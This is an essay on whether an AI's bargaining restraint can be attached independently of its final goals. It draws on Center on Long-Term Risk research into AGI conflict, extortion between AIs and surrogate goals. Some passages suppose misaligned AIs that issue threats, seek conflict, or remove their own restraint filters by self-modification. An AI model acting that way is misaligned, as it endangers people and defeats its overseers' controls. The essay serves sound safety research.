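# Whether an AI's bargaining dispositions can be independent of its final goals

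## The idea of giving an AI restraint without knowing its goals

An AI's *bargaining disposition* is its stable tendency to make demands, threats and concessions, and respond to those of others, in particular ways. Its *final goals* are the outcomes it pursues for their own sake. Researchers who worry about destructive conflict between AI systems want to know how independent the disposition can be of the goals. If restraint in bargaining were a *modular add-on* that developers could attach to an AI without knowing or changing its final goals, it would be worth attaching to every powerful system, including those with goals their developers didn't intend. If restraint depends on the goals, a developer who has lost control of an AI's goals has probably lost control of its restraint too.

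Theorists usually model a final goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. This total is the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest one. The goal can be about anything, so the same mathematics describes an AI that wants to cure diseases and one that wants to make as many paperclips as possible.

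Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) follows the economist Thomas Schelling in using "bargaining" to mean any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources. Litigation and algorithmic trading count, as would diplomacy between national AI projects.

### Two AIs and 100 units

Suppose two AIs, A and B, dispute 100 units of some resource. Fighting destroys 40 units, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 60. Suppose also that both have linear utility, so 60 units are twice as good as 30, and that neither cares what happens to the other. Then a fight is worth ½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30 to each, and both prefer any split that gives each side more than 30. A's share can be anything between 30 and 70. The settlements that every party prefers to fighting make up the *bargaining range*, which here is 40 units wide, the amount that fighting would destroy.

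The general form comes from the study of war between states. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jesse Clifton considers two sides that could fight over a prize worth *d* to each. The first side wins with probability *p*, and each side loses *c* by fighting. Fighting is then worth *pd − c* to the first side and *(1 − p)d − c* to the second. If they can divide the prize, the first side does better than fighting with any share above *pd − c*, and the second does better as long as the first side's share is below *pd + c*. The range of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting is therefore *2c* wide, and it exists whenever *c* is greater than zero. Setting *d* = 100, *p* = ½ and *c* = 20 gives the numbers above.

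Suppose A demands 60 and threatens to fight if B refuses. If B knows that a fight is worth only 30 to A, B can refuse and offer 40, expecting A to accept because 40 is better than fighting. A's threat is then empty. Clifton describes the same logic for one-off threats in general, where carrying out the threat is costly and comes too late to change the target's choice. A threat becomes credible if the threatener has a reputation to protect or has removed its own option to back down. Some agents also carry out threats when backing down would leave them better off. In the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing, people typically reject unfair offers at their own expense.

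### Why capable agents may still fight

If A and B do fight, both like the outcome less than, say, an even split. A fight is a *costly conflict* if every party likes its outcome less than some available settlement. It's a puzzle why intelligent agents would ever fight this way. In the 2022 post *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni list causes, building on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 explanations for war. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Leaving aside a few edge cases they consider implausible, the three argue that costly conflict between agents who maximise expected utility requires private information, an inability to commit, or miscoordination.

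The first case is private information, where A doesn't know how strong B is. B may be A's equal, with the same numbers as before, or B may be weak, with a one-in-six chance of winning, so that a fight is worth 10 to B and 50 to A. A can offer B 30 units, which B accepts either way, and keep 70. Or A can make a tougher offer of 10, which a weak B accepts and a strong B answers by fighting. If A believes B is weak with probability *q*, the tougher offer is worth 90*q* + 30(1 − *q*) to A, which is more than 70 when *q* is above two thirds. So if A is three quarters sure that B is weak, it will make the tougher offer and accept a one-in-four chance of a fight that leaves both worse off than a settlement would have.

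A strong B can't convince A just by announcing its strength, because a weak B would announce the same thing. B needs proof, but it may be unable to give any, or doing so may expose a vulnerability that A could exploit. Clifton suggests a remedy that humans lack, in which each AI copies itself and the copies inspect one another, then report back only the information needed to reach a deal.

Two sides with full information can still end up fighting if they can't commit to a deal. Suppose B is growing and would be certain to win a fight by next year. A fight would then be worth nothing to A, so B could demand nearly all of the 100 units. A fight today is still worth 30 to A. B would promise A 40 units permanently in return for peace, and A would accept, but if nothing will hold B to the promise next year, A has reason to attack now. A similar problem arises when the prize can't be divided. Two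 countries that both want one holy site could draw lots for it, but the loser has no reason to honour the result unless something binds it.

DiGiovanni gives a simple case of miscoordination in the *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 of the 100 units of a resource, and there is a delay before either can check what the other has done. Both lock in the demand. The demands add up to 120 units, so the AIs fight, and each gets an expected 30. If only one had locked in the demand, the other would have been left with 40.

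Two AIs can make incompatible demands without either being foolish. Suppose each must demand either 40 or 60, and each gets what it demanded if the demands are compatible. Demanding 40 guarantees 40. Demanding 60 yields 60 if the other AI demands 40 and an expected 30 if the other also demands 60, so it has the higher expected payoff when the chance that the other demands 40 is above one third. Each AI can reasonably believe the chance is that high, and both can be wrong.

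In all these cases both AIs would rather have settled, but some preferences make fighting attractive in itself, or at least less unattractive. An agent with pure spite behaves as though its goal were to minimise another agent's utility. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept anything except its own preferred settlement. At these extremes there may be no settlement that everyone prefers to fighting, in which case the conflict is not "costly" in the defined sense, even if it is very destructive. Clifton thinks the pure cases are unlikely and treats them as the far end of a spectrum of conflict-prone preferences, which also includes a taste for risk. Preferences on this spectrum shrink the bargaining range, which makes the other causes of conflict more dangerous.

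Very capable AIs might foresee such conflicts and avoid them by letting others inspect their copies, or by jointly building a successor system whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni take this possibility seriously, but they think it could fail in several ways. Early in a race between AI systems, an AI that spends time making itself transparent might lose the lead to a rival. AIs might become able to start a destructive conflict before they can redesign themselves. And a whole civilisation's willingness to fight might be too complicated for anyone to verify. Even when disclosure and commitment both work perfectly, agents can still make incompatible demands, because they will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. A greater ability to commit could even make this kind of conflict more likely.

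### Where the idea comes from

Much of the work on restraint in AI bargaining comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that tries to reduce s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. Its researchers began studying bargaining because they were concerned about threats. An AI that wants concessions from an altruistic agent could threaten to cause what the altruist most wants to prevent, and CLR thought such threats might be among the largest sources of expected future suffering.

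Clifton's 2020 agenda for CLR aimed to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among transformative AI systems, meaning those whose effect on the world would rival the agricultural or industrial revolution. Part of it concerns "peaceful bargaining strategies", which avoid destructive conflict and which rational agents would prefer to strategies that lead to it. If a strategy serves any rational agent better than fighting does, it can be recommended without knowing what the agent wants, and this is one source of the hope for a bargaining rule that could be attached to an AI whatever its goals. Clifton was not confident that AIs would use such strategies by default, partly because human overseers might dictate the bargaining, and partly because training in populations of competing agents could produce rough bargaining habits like those people have.

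A broader research programme took shape in the same year. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, defined cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They wanted to study capabilities such as understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), explained that cooperative AI aims to help agents cooperate more effectively while holding their preferences fixed, and that making the agents kinder is a separate project.

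Skill at finding deals depends very little on final goals, since a paperclip maximiser and a philanthropist would both gain from it. But an AI can have this skill without restraint. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones. The ability to make commitments is the obvious example, because it makes both promises and threats believable.

In their 2022 sequence, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni ask when technical work on conflict would add anything to ordinary alignment work. They give two necessary conditions. AGIs must be liable to fight despite the material losses, and *intent alignment*, meaning that an AI tries to do what its overseers want, must be either insufficient or unnecessary for reducing conflict. The "unnecessary" case is relevant to restraint without known goals, because in that case developers can still make an AI less likely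 to cause conflict even if intent alignment fails. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni care about this because a misaligned AI that fights may bring about something worse than human extinction.

*When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), the last post in the sequence, says that steering a misaligned AI's conflict behaviour in any particular direction seems difficult. It argues that coarse changes to an AI's preferences, such as making it less spiteful, are more likely to work than fine-grained changes to how it bargains, such as making it cautious about commitments. The post reserves most of the detailed work on bargaining for AIs that already try to do what their overseers want, and describes a possible manual that would tell those overseers which kinds of reasoning to encourage. For AIs that may be misaligned, it suggests training that avoids selecting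 for conflict-seeking preferences and inflexible commitments, and argues that developers might manage this without predicting the AI's exact goals.

Lukas Finnveden approached the matter from the other end, in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), by asking which properties people should want in a misaligned AI if they were going to get one anyway. He named four that might improve its dealings with humans, with other AIs or with alien civilisations:

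- a decision theory that favours cooperation, for example one on which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose;
- no spiteful preferences;
- diminishing returns to resources, so that each further unit matters less to the AI than the one before;
- "porous" values, which distant civilisations could easily satisfy.

He also hoped that such an AI might have some intrinsic concern for humans getting what they want. An AI that wanted the whole universe could leave people the solar system and give up almost nothing. He thought all of this was far worse than building an aligned AI.

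Three of the four properties concern what the AI values. A spiteful AI with a rule against acting on its spite would have restraint attached to an unchanged goal, but an AI without spite would not. The exception is the first property, a decision theory, which is a way of choosing that could in principle serve many goals.

In *Plan B*, a talk about training language models to fail less severely, Julian Stastny (2025) raised an objection to his own project: if developers can influence a misaligned AI at all, why can't they align it fully? Finnveden answers that some properties may be harder to instil than others. Corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction and shutdown, may be unnatural for a capable agent, but that wouldn't mean spite is equally hard to influence. Stastny agrees that partial influence is plausible, but he is very uncertain which properties are worth instilling.

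The Center on Long-Term Risk is still working on both approaches. Its *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes one stream of experiments on personality traits in language models, recently narrowed to malevolent traits, and another on *safe Pareto improvements*. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every agent at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. One example is giving an agent a surrogate goal, which is meant to attract threats and is harmless if violated. Safe Pareto improvements come closest to a rule that developers could add to an AI without knowing its goals.

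None of these papers claims that restraint is compatible with every possible goal system. The claim is worth testing as a limiting case because its counterexamples show which goals and beliefs restraint depends on. The opposing view is that bargaining behaviour follows from an agent's values together with its *world model*, meaning its beliefs about its situation and about the strength, aims and likely behaviour of others. An agent that values harm to its rival, or expects to win with few losses, has a reason to fight, and a rule of restraint does not remove that reason. On this view, the agent also has a reason to get rid of the rule.

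## What it means for a disposition to be independent of a goal

Researchers who argue about whether restraint can be independent of goals are often answering different questions. Take a very simple rule, "never strike first", and an AI whose final goal its designers don't know. There are at least five things to ask:

1. Can someone state the rule without naming the AI's goal?
2. Can a designer install the rule without knowing the goal?
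3. Does the rule leave the AI's other behaviour unchanged?
4. Does the rule reduce conflict whatever the goal?
5. Would the AI keep the rule whatever its goal?

A yes to one of these doesn't guarantee a yes to the next.

### Testing a rule against first strikes

Stating a rule without mentioning the AI's goals is the easy part. "Never strike first", for example, doesn't mention paperclips or diseases. The rule needs a definition of a strike, which is difficult because what hurts a victim depends on what the victim values. But a designer can settle for a list of acts (using weapons, sabotage, seizing property) that doesn't mention the goals of the AI that has to follow the rule.

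Installing the rule can be harder, because the method may depend on the AI's goal. If the AI acts only by sending commands to other machines, a designer can add a filter that blocks every command on the list, whatever the AI's goal. But to train the rule into a neural network, the designer has to present situations where striking first is tempting and reward the AI for holding back, and what is tempting depends on the goal. An AI that wants paperclips might be tempted to seize an undefended steel mill, while one that wants to prove theorems would sooner seize a data centre. If the training contains only steel mills, the theorem-proving AI is never tempted and may learn nothing about resisting temptation.

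Suppose the designer uses the filter and it works perfectly. Recall the case where A and B dispute 100 units and B is growing. A fight is worth 30 units to A today and nothing next year, so without the filter A attacks now. With the filter it can't attack, but it still wants the units. Fortifications that would preserve its current chances of winning until next year are now worth up to 30 units to A. It might also pay a third AI to attack B, or provoke B into attacking. The filter blocks one kind of command, but it also changes much of A's other behaviour.

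In other cases, the rule changes nothing else but also does no good. When A was three quarters sure that B was weak, it offered B only 10 units, and a strong B answered by fighting. A never struck first, and it would have made the same offer under the rule, so the chance of a fight would still have been one in four.

A stricter rule, "never strike", could make things worse by ruling out retaliation. Gregory Kavka, in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate, and is confident the threat will work if it really intends to carry it out. "Never strike first" permits retaliation, but whether the AI would retaliate depends on its goal. An A that cares only about its units may not bother to hit back, and a B that knows this has little to fear. A vengeful A would hit back, so B would leave it alone. Whether the same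 rule prevents an attack can therefore depend on the AI's goal.

Now suppose that A and B both have the filter and that neither can get around it. Then neither can start a fight, whatever its goal. But suppose they have agreed to split the 100 units evenly, and A then discovers a surprise attack that would win it 90. A would gain 40 units by removing its own filter while B keeps B's. If A can modify itself, it has a reason to remove the filter, unless its goal includes keeping the peace. A disposition is *reflectively stable* if the agent would choose to keep it when it could change itself. The filter prevents conflict under every goal but is reflectively stable only under some.

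### What the designer, the agent and its counterpart must know

A designer can write a rule that constantly uses a goal without knowing what the goal is. For example, a programmer can write a sorting routine without knowing what other people will sort with it. The routine takes a list and a comparison function, which determines which of any two items comes first. The same routine can sort names alphabetically or flights by price, depending on the comparison function it is given.

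A bargaining rule could work the same way: "before fighting, work out what the fight is worth to you, and propose a split that you and the other side both prefer to fighting". We can apply this rule to the original dispute, where a fight gives each side an even chance of getting 60 units.

- An AI with linear utility will, as before, settle for anything above 30 units.
- A cautious AI whose utility is the square root of its units values the fight at ½√60, or about 3.87. It gets the same utility from 15 units for certain, so it will settle for anything above 15.
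- A gambler whose utility is the fourth power of its units finds the fight as good as about 50.5 units for certain.

If two such gamblers meet, no split of 100 units gives both of them more than 50.5, so the rule produces no proposal. Both would prefer tossing a coin for all 100 units to fighting over 60, but they would need some way to make the loser accept the result. The designer wrote a single rule without knowing any of these goals, and the goals determined whether it produced a settlement.

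The designer needs to know where the AI's preferences are and what form they take. A sorting routine works because a programmer gives it a comparison function. A trained neural network's goal isn't supplied separately in this way, so the designer must either find it in the network or rely on the network to consult it correctly. The preferences also have to be consistent. If a comparison function puts apples before bananas, bananas before cherries and cherries before apples, the sorted list will depend on the order in which the items arrived. An AI with preferences like these would bargain just as arbitrarily.

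The agent needs to know more than the designer, because it has to evaluate its own options and estimate what a fight is worth to the other side. If A thinks B will settle for 25 units when B's minimum is 30, A can follow the rule and still end up in a fight.

How well a rule works also depends on what the counterpart knows. A's rule against striking first will make B feel safer only if B can tell that A has the rule, though B needn't know what A wants. With the settlement rule, B would also like to know A's goal, because an ordinary A could pretend to be a gambler and insist that it won't take less than 50. So developers might install a rule without knowing the AI's goal, then find that it works well only if the AI's rivals know the goal.

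### Forerunners in philosophy

The best-known claim about the independence of an AI's goals is the *orthogonality thesis*, which Nick Bostrom (2012) defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. It is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allowed some exceptions: a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also claimed only that the combinations are possible, not that it would be easy to give a superintelligent AI a chosen goal. Stuart Armstrong argued for a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*.

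The orthogonality thesis doesn't say that any bargaining disposition can go with any goal. Bostrom argues for the thesis by saying that a search for good plans can serve any goal. But such a search picks whichever plan serves the goal best, and sometimes that plan is a first strike. If anything, this makes a capable planner less likely to show restraint that its goal doesn't support.

The political philosopher Robert Nozick's *side constraints* are closer to what the designer wants. Nozick held that people's rights limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, and that respecting rights differs from trying to minimise violations of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the example of someone who can prevent three murders only by committing one. That person should kill if the goal is to minimise murders, but must refuse if not murdering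 is a side constraint.

"Never strike first" can likewise be a constraint or a goal. Suppose an AI could prevent two wars between its neighbours by attacking one of those neighbours. An AI that wants as few first strikes as possible would attack, but one that treats the rule as a side constraint would not. Someone negotiating with the AI would want to know which kind it was. Nozick, however, defended side constraints on the moral ground that people are ends in themselves and nobody may sacrifice one person for the benefit of others. That may be a reason for an agent to accept the constraint, but it doesn't imply that an AI with an arbitrary goal would.

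### Gauthier's constrained maximisation

David Gauthier tried to defend a disposition on grounds that would appeal to agents with any preferences. He started from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who maximise their own utility get 1 each instead of 2.

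According to Stephen Darwall, Gauthier thought the theory that it is always rational to maximise one's utility is self-defeating, because people who live by it often can't make agreements that would leave them better off. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier proposed *constrained maximisation* instead. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others who have the same disposition, and behaves like an ordinary, "straightforward" maximiser with everyone else. Duncan MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises the argument that it is rational to acquire this disposition because it brings the highest utility one can practically attain in dealings with others, and rational to act on it once one has it.

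An agent's utility can be about almost anything. In Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994), an agent may aim for the whole world to go as well as possible from its own point of view. Robert Sugden makes a similar point about games in general in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*. In his example, two footballers must both go left or both go right to have a chance of scoring, and they face the same problem whether they want to score for a bonus or for the team.

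But each player has to prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and some goals fail this condition. If a player wants only to maximise the gap between its own score and the other's, it values mutual cooperation at 2 − 2 = 0 and mutual defection at 1 − 1 = 0, so it gains nothing from an agreement to cooperate.

Players must also be able to read one another's dispositions. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can tell what they are like better than by guessing, though not perfectly. A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind, cooperates, and gets 0. Anyone who doesn't cooperate defects. With the payoffs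 above, the expected scores against a random member of the population are:

- constrained maximiser: 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2*rq*

The constrained maximiser does better when *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they have to recognise one another more than three times as often as they are fooled by an impostor. If only a tenth are, they have to do so more than eleven times as often. If nobody can tell the two types apart, *p* equals *q* and the constrained maximiser never does better. AIs that could inspect copies of one another might tell the types apart far better than people can, unless they were also better at faking the disposition.

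This calculation treats *r* as fixed, as though the other players had already chosen their dispositions. Maarten Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined Gauthier's model but still found a flaw here. He argued that the model may apply only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone else is also choosing a disposition, each player's best choice depends on what the others choose, and Gauthier's argument doesn't establish which choice is best.

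Derek Parfit (2001) objected to the inference that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. It could be in someone's interests to become trustworthy, and rational to bring that about, yet still be irrational to keep a particular promise when the time comes. Parfit added that the same reasoning applies to threats, since it could also be in someone's interests to be disposed to carry out their own threats or to ignore other people's.

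According to MacIntosh's later paper on assurances and threats, Gauthier's 1984 theory was meant to make it rational both to keep assurances and to carry out deterrent threats, while his 1994 theory was meant to make it rational only to keep assurances. MacIntosh argues that both theories fail because they recommend the same actions as ordinary maximisation. He thinks the correct theory would count both assurances and threats as rational.

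The point about threats matters more than the question of what counts as rational to anyone hoping to find restraint that suits every goal. If A is visibly locked into demanding 60 units and B isn't, B settles for 40. A's disposition then benefits A, just as trustworthiness benefits an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it would help with any goal that more units would serve. If agents adopt whatever dispositions benefit them when others can see them, some will become trustworthy and others will become bullies, and two bullies with matching demands will fight.

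### Whether goals and dispositions are really separate

It isn't always clear that an agent's goal is one thing and its disposition another, as the five questions assume. Bostrom notes that an agent might miss out on good deals because others don't trust it, so it might make honouring its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. Its promise-keeping would then be both a bargaining disposition and a final goal. One can also describe a surrogate goal either as something extra that the agent wants or as a policy for responding to threats.

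Behaviour alone doesn't show whether an AI's bargaining disposition is independent of its goal. Suppose an AI accepts 35 units when it could have had 50. It may not care much about units, it may be a poor negotiator, or it may want units badly but follow a rule against pressing its advantage.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann gave this problem a mathematical form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They were studying how an AI could learn what humans want, but the mathematics applies to other agents too. They describe an agent by a *reward function* R, which gives a number to each action in each state, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a *policy*, meaning a choice of action for every state. An observer sees only the policy and tries to work out the pair (p, R) that produced it.

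The trouble is that for any policy and any reward function at all, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One can simply define a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. For an AI that collects resources and never strikes first, all of these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows the policy | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and simply behaves this way |
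| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in the policy, 0 for any other | It wants to do exactly what it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in the policy, 0 for any other | It dislikes exactly what it does and always does it |
| Pursues rewards but never strikes first | Higher for more resources | It wants resources and follows a rule |
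| Reverses the sign of every reward, then plans like the one above | Lower for more resources | It wants to lose resources and always does the opposite |

Most people would find the fourth row the most sensible, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't pick it out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The first three pairs in the table take only a few more lines of code than the policy, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The last pair only adds two minus signs to the fourth, so it is about as simple as the fourth.

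A sensible pair is probably more complex than the first three, because it has to specify which of the agent's choices are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people want would have to separate the effect of the digits from their real taste for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some such assumptions.

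Moral philosophers face a similar problem. *Consequentialism* is the view that the right action is the one with the best outcome. Its defenders can restate many rival theories in consequentialist terms by changing what makes an outcome good, which is called *consequentializing*. Campbell Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) quotes James Dreier's recipe for doing so. If a theory forbids breaking promises, the consequentialist counts a broken promise as a bad consequence. If the prohibition is absolute, that consequence outweighs everything else. Douglas Portmore's *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007) argues that this works for any plausible theory.

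In the same way, "never strike first" becomes a strong preference for outcomes in which the AI hasn't struck first. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses AI researcher Rohin Shah's more general point that any behaviour, even random twitching, maximises some utility function. On this view, adding a rule to an AI just means changing its goal.

Brown thinks the recipe has limits, because no single ranking of outcomes that everyone shares can reproduce Nozick's side constraints. Those constraints require each person to avoid committing violations, even if others then commit more. This limit doesn't help much with AIs, since an AI's utility function need not be shared and can single out that AI's actions.

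Another of Brown's counterexamples applies better to bargaining. Suppose an AI will accept any deal worth at least 80% of the best one on the table. If offered deals worth 120, 100 and 80, it would accept either of the first two but refuse the 80. If offered 100, 80 and 60, it would accept either the 100 or the 80. No fixed ranking of deals produces both results if the AI always picks from the top, because the 100 would have to rank above the 80 in the first case and tie with it in the second. Rewriting the rule as a preference requires counting the deals the AI turned down as part of the outcome.

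Even where the recipe works, it can produce a strange preference. Suppose striking first today would save an AI from having to strike first twice next year. An AI that wanted to minimise its own first strikes would attack today, while one following the rule would not. To match the rule, the preference has to concern only what the AI is doing at that moment. If avoiding a first strike outweighs everything else, an AI that maximises expected utility would give up all 100 units to reduce its chance of striking first by a millionth. A filter on its commands would not make it do this. Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* treats whether one should consequentialize a theory as a more important question than whether one can.

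### Evidence beyond observed choices

If observed choices fit many combinations of goal and disposition, researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. One source is the AI's behaviour in new situations. An AI that has never struck first in a thousand disputes might be following a rule against it, or it might have expected to lose each time. Testers can simulate a dispute that it would be sure to win. If it strikes first, the rule wasn't what held it back before. If it holds back and doesn't suspect a test, fear of losing is no longer a good explanation.

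More tests of this kind won't rule out every alternative. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible state, and the strange pairs in the table still fit that behavior. But their result also assumes that the observer knows nothing about how the agent works, whereas developers can examine and change an AI's internals.

A sorting routine and a program that stores the right answer for every list someone might give it produce identical outputs. But if a programmer changes the routine's comparison function from alphabetical order to length, the routine will produce a new order, while the stored answers will stay the same. In an AI with a separate command filter, engineers could remove the filter and see whether the AI pursues the same ends by more violent means. Researchers could try something similar with a neural network by finding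 and altering whatever represents its goal, but the network may have no part that represents only the goal.

Retraining gives a cruder test that doesn't require finding the parts. Suppose an AI avoids first strikes because fighting destroys resources it wants. If developers retrain it towards a goal that doesn't need those resources, its restraint should weaken, whereas restraint that came from a rule separate from the goal should survive. Retraining could also damage a separate rule by accident, so the developers would need to compare the result with an equal amount of retraining that doesn't change the goal.

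All of these tests need a way to decide what counts as the goal. One comes from Sugden's reading of game theory, in which a player's payoffs represent the preferences it shows when no other rational agent is involved and leave open how it will act in a game. Researchers could first offer an AI choices such as 30 units for certain or an even chance of 60, and work out its utility function from the answers. They could then have it bargain with another agent over the same units. If it demands less than its utility function and its beliefs about the other agent would predict, the difference measures its bargaining disposition. Treating solitary choices as the guide to what the AI really wants is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If an AI cares about how it treats others, this method would mistake that part of its goal for a bargaining disposition, because the preference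 shows up only when others are present.

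## Surrogate goals: adding a harmless goal that attracts threats

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a designer gives an AI to draw threats away from what really matters. Suppose an AI agent runs Bob's business, and a competitor, Alice, wants him out of the local market. She threatens to spend $100 on ads attacking the business unless the agent pulls it out of that market. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) proposes that Bob make his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the ads. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and she is as likely to get her way as before. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

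Caspar Oesterheld first proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann published the first version and coined the term in a 2017 post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised the idea to other changes in how agents play a game in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021).

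Bob has other defences, but they are harder to use or provoke more resistance. He could pay Alice to leave him alone, but to set the amount he would have to estimate how much she expects to gain by threatening him. He could commit his agent to refusing every threat, but that would leave Alice worse off, so she might rush to commit to carrying out her threats even if he refuses. With a surrogate goal, Bob doesn't have to judge who would win the dispute, and Alice has no reason to object.

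### What the designer adds

In Baumann's example, an agent with utility function *U* wants money but cares more about survival, so someone could extort money from it with a death threat. The agent changes its utility function to *U′ = U + V*, where *V* is a large negative number if a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm exists, and zero otherwise.

Suppose the agent's death lowers *U* by 1,000, and the sphere lowers *V* by 1,000. A threatener can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere. The agent takes this as seriously as a death threat and may well pay. If it refuses and the threatener makes the sphere, the outcome is 1,000 worse by the agent's new goal, *U′*, but no worse by its original goal, *U*.

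An agent with a surrogate goal can still lose money to extortion, and the extortionist can use that money to become more powerful. The surrogate goal also helps only against harm that someone threatens purely as leverage. A thief who wants Bob's stock for its own sake has no reason to burn banknotes instead of stealing the stock.

### Getting the weight right

Suppose Alice now demands cash from Bob's agent and threatens to run ads that would cost Bob $500. The agent knows that if it refuses, she will run them with 50% probability. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) uses a simple rule in which the target pays if the demand is smaller than the harm multiplied by the probability that the threatener carries out the threat. Bob's agent will therefore pay any demand below ½ × $500 = $250. Alice overestimates the damage and demands $300, so the agent refuses.

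| How bad the agent considers the burning | Most it will pay to stop the burning | What Alice threatens | What the agent does | Bob's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not bad at all (no surrogate goal) | $0 | Ads | Refuses | $250 |
| Half as bad as the ads | $125 | Ads | Refuses | $250 |
| As bad as the ads | $250 | Burning | Refuses | $0 |
| Twice as bad as the ads | $500 | Burning | Pays | $300 |

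With the correct weight, Bob saves $250, which is the harm from the ads multiplied by the chance that Alice would have run them. Alice's expected cost is $50 either way. If she had demanded $200, the agent would have paid with or without the surrogate goal, and Bob would have saved nothing.

The surrogate goal has no effect if its weight is too low, because Alice keeps threatening the ads and the agent responds as it always did. But too high a weight can leave Bob worse off than having no surrogate goal. In the last row, he pays $300 to prevent a bonfire that wouldn't have hurt him, and Alice could have asked for nearly $500.

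When the weights are exactly equal, Alice has no reason to prefer burning, so she might still threaten ads. Bob could make the agent care very slightly more about the burning, or make it less willing to give in to threats of ads. Oesterheld described the second approach in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). He imagines opening a dummy bank account, telling his AI to care about it as much as his real one, and telling the AI never to give in to threats against the real one. Oesterheld and colleagues point out the risk that some threateners may ignore the surrogate goal out of incompetence. The AI would then refuse real threats that it would previously have given in to.

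### How much each requirement depends on the original goal

Baumann lists several conditions that a surrogate goal should meet. Some require almost no knowledge of *U*, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to add a surrogate goal to an AI with unknown goals, but others require knowing a lot about *U*.

The surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with what the agent does when nobody is threatening it. Platinum spheres of the exact size that *V* penalizes don't normally occur, so the agent can ignore *V* almost all the time. To choose such an object, a designer needs to know what is rare in the world but needs to know very little about *U*. Baumann would prefer a dormant goal that counts a sphere as bad only if someone makes it as part of a threat. The agent would then have to distinguish threats from offers of trade, which he considers difficult. Making that distinction depends more on knowing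 the other side's motives than on knowing *U*.

The surrogate goal should also be *orthogonal* to the original one, so that a single act can't violate both. If an agent that wants to survive adopts the surrogate goal of preventing murder, a death threat targets both goals. A designer needs to know enough about *U* to avoid such an overlap, but an arbitrary object will be unrelated to most goals. Even then, a threatener who wants to raise the stakes might threaten death and the sphere together. Baumann suggests making *V* worse for larger spheres, so that the threatener can raise the stakes with a bigger sphere instead.

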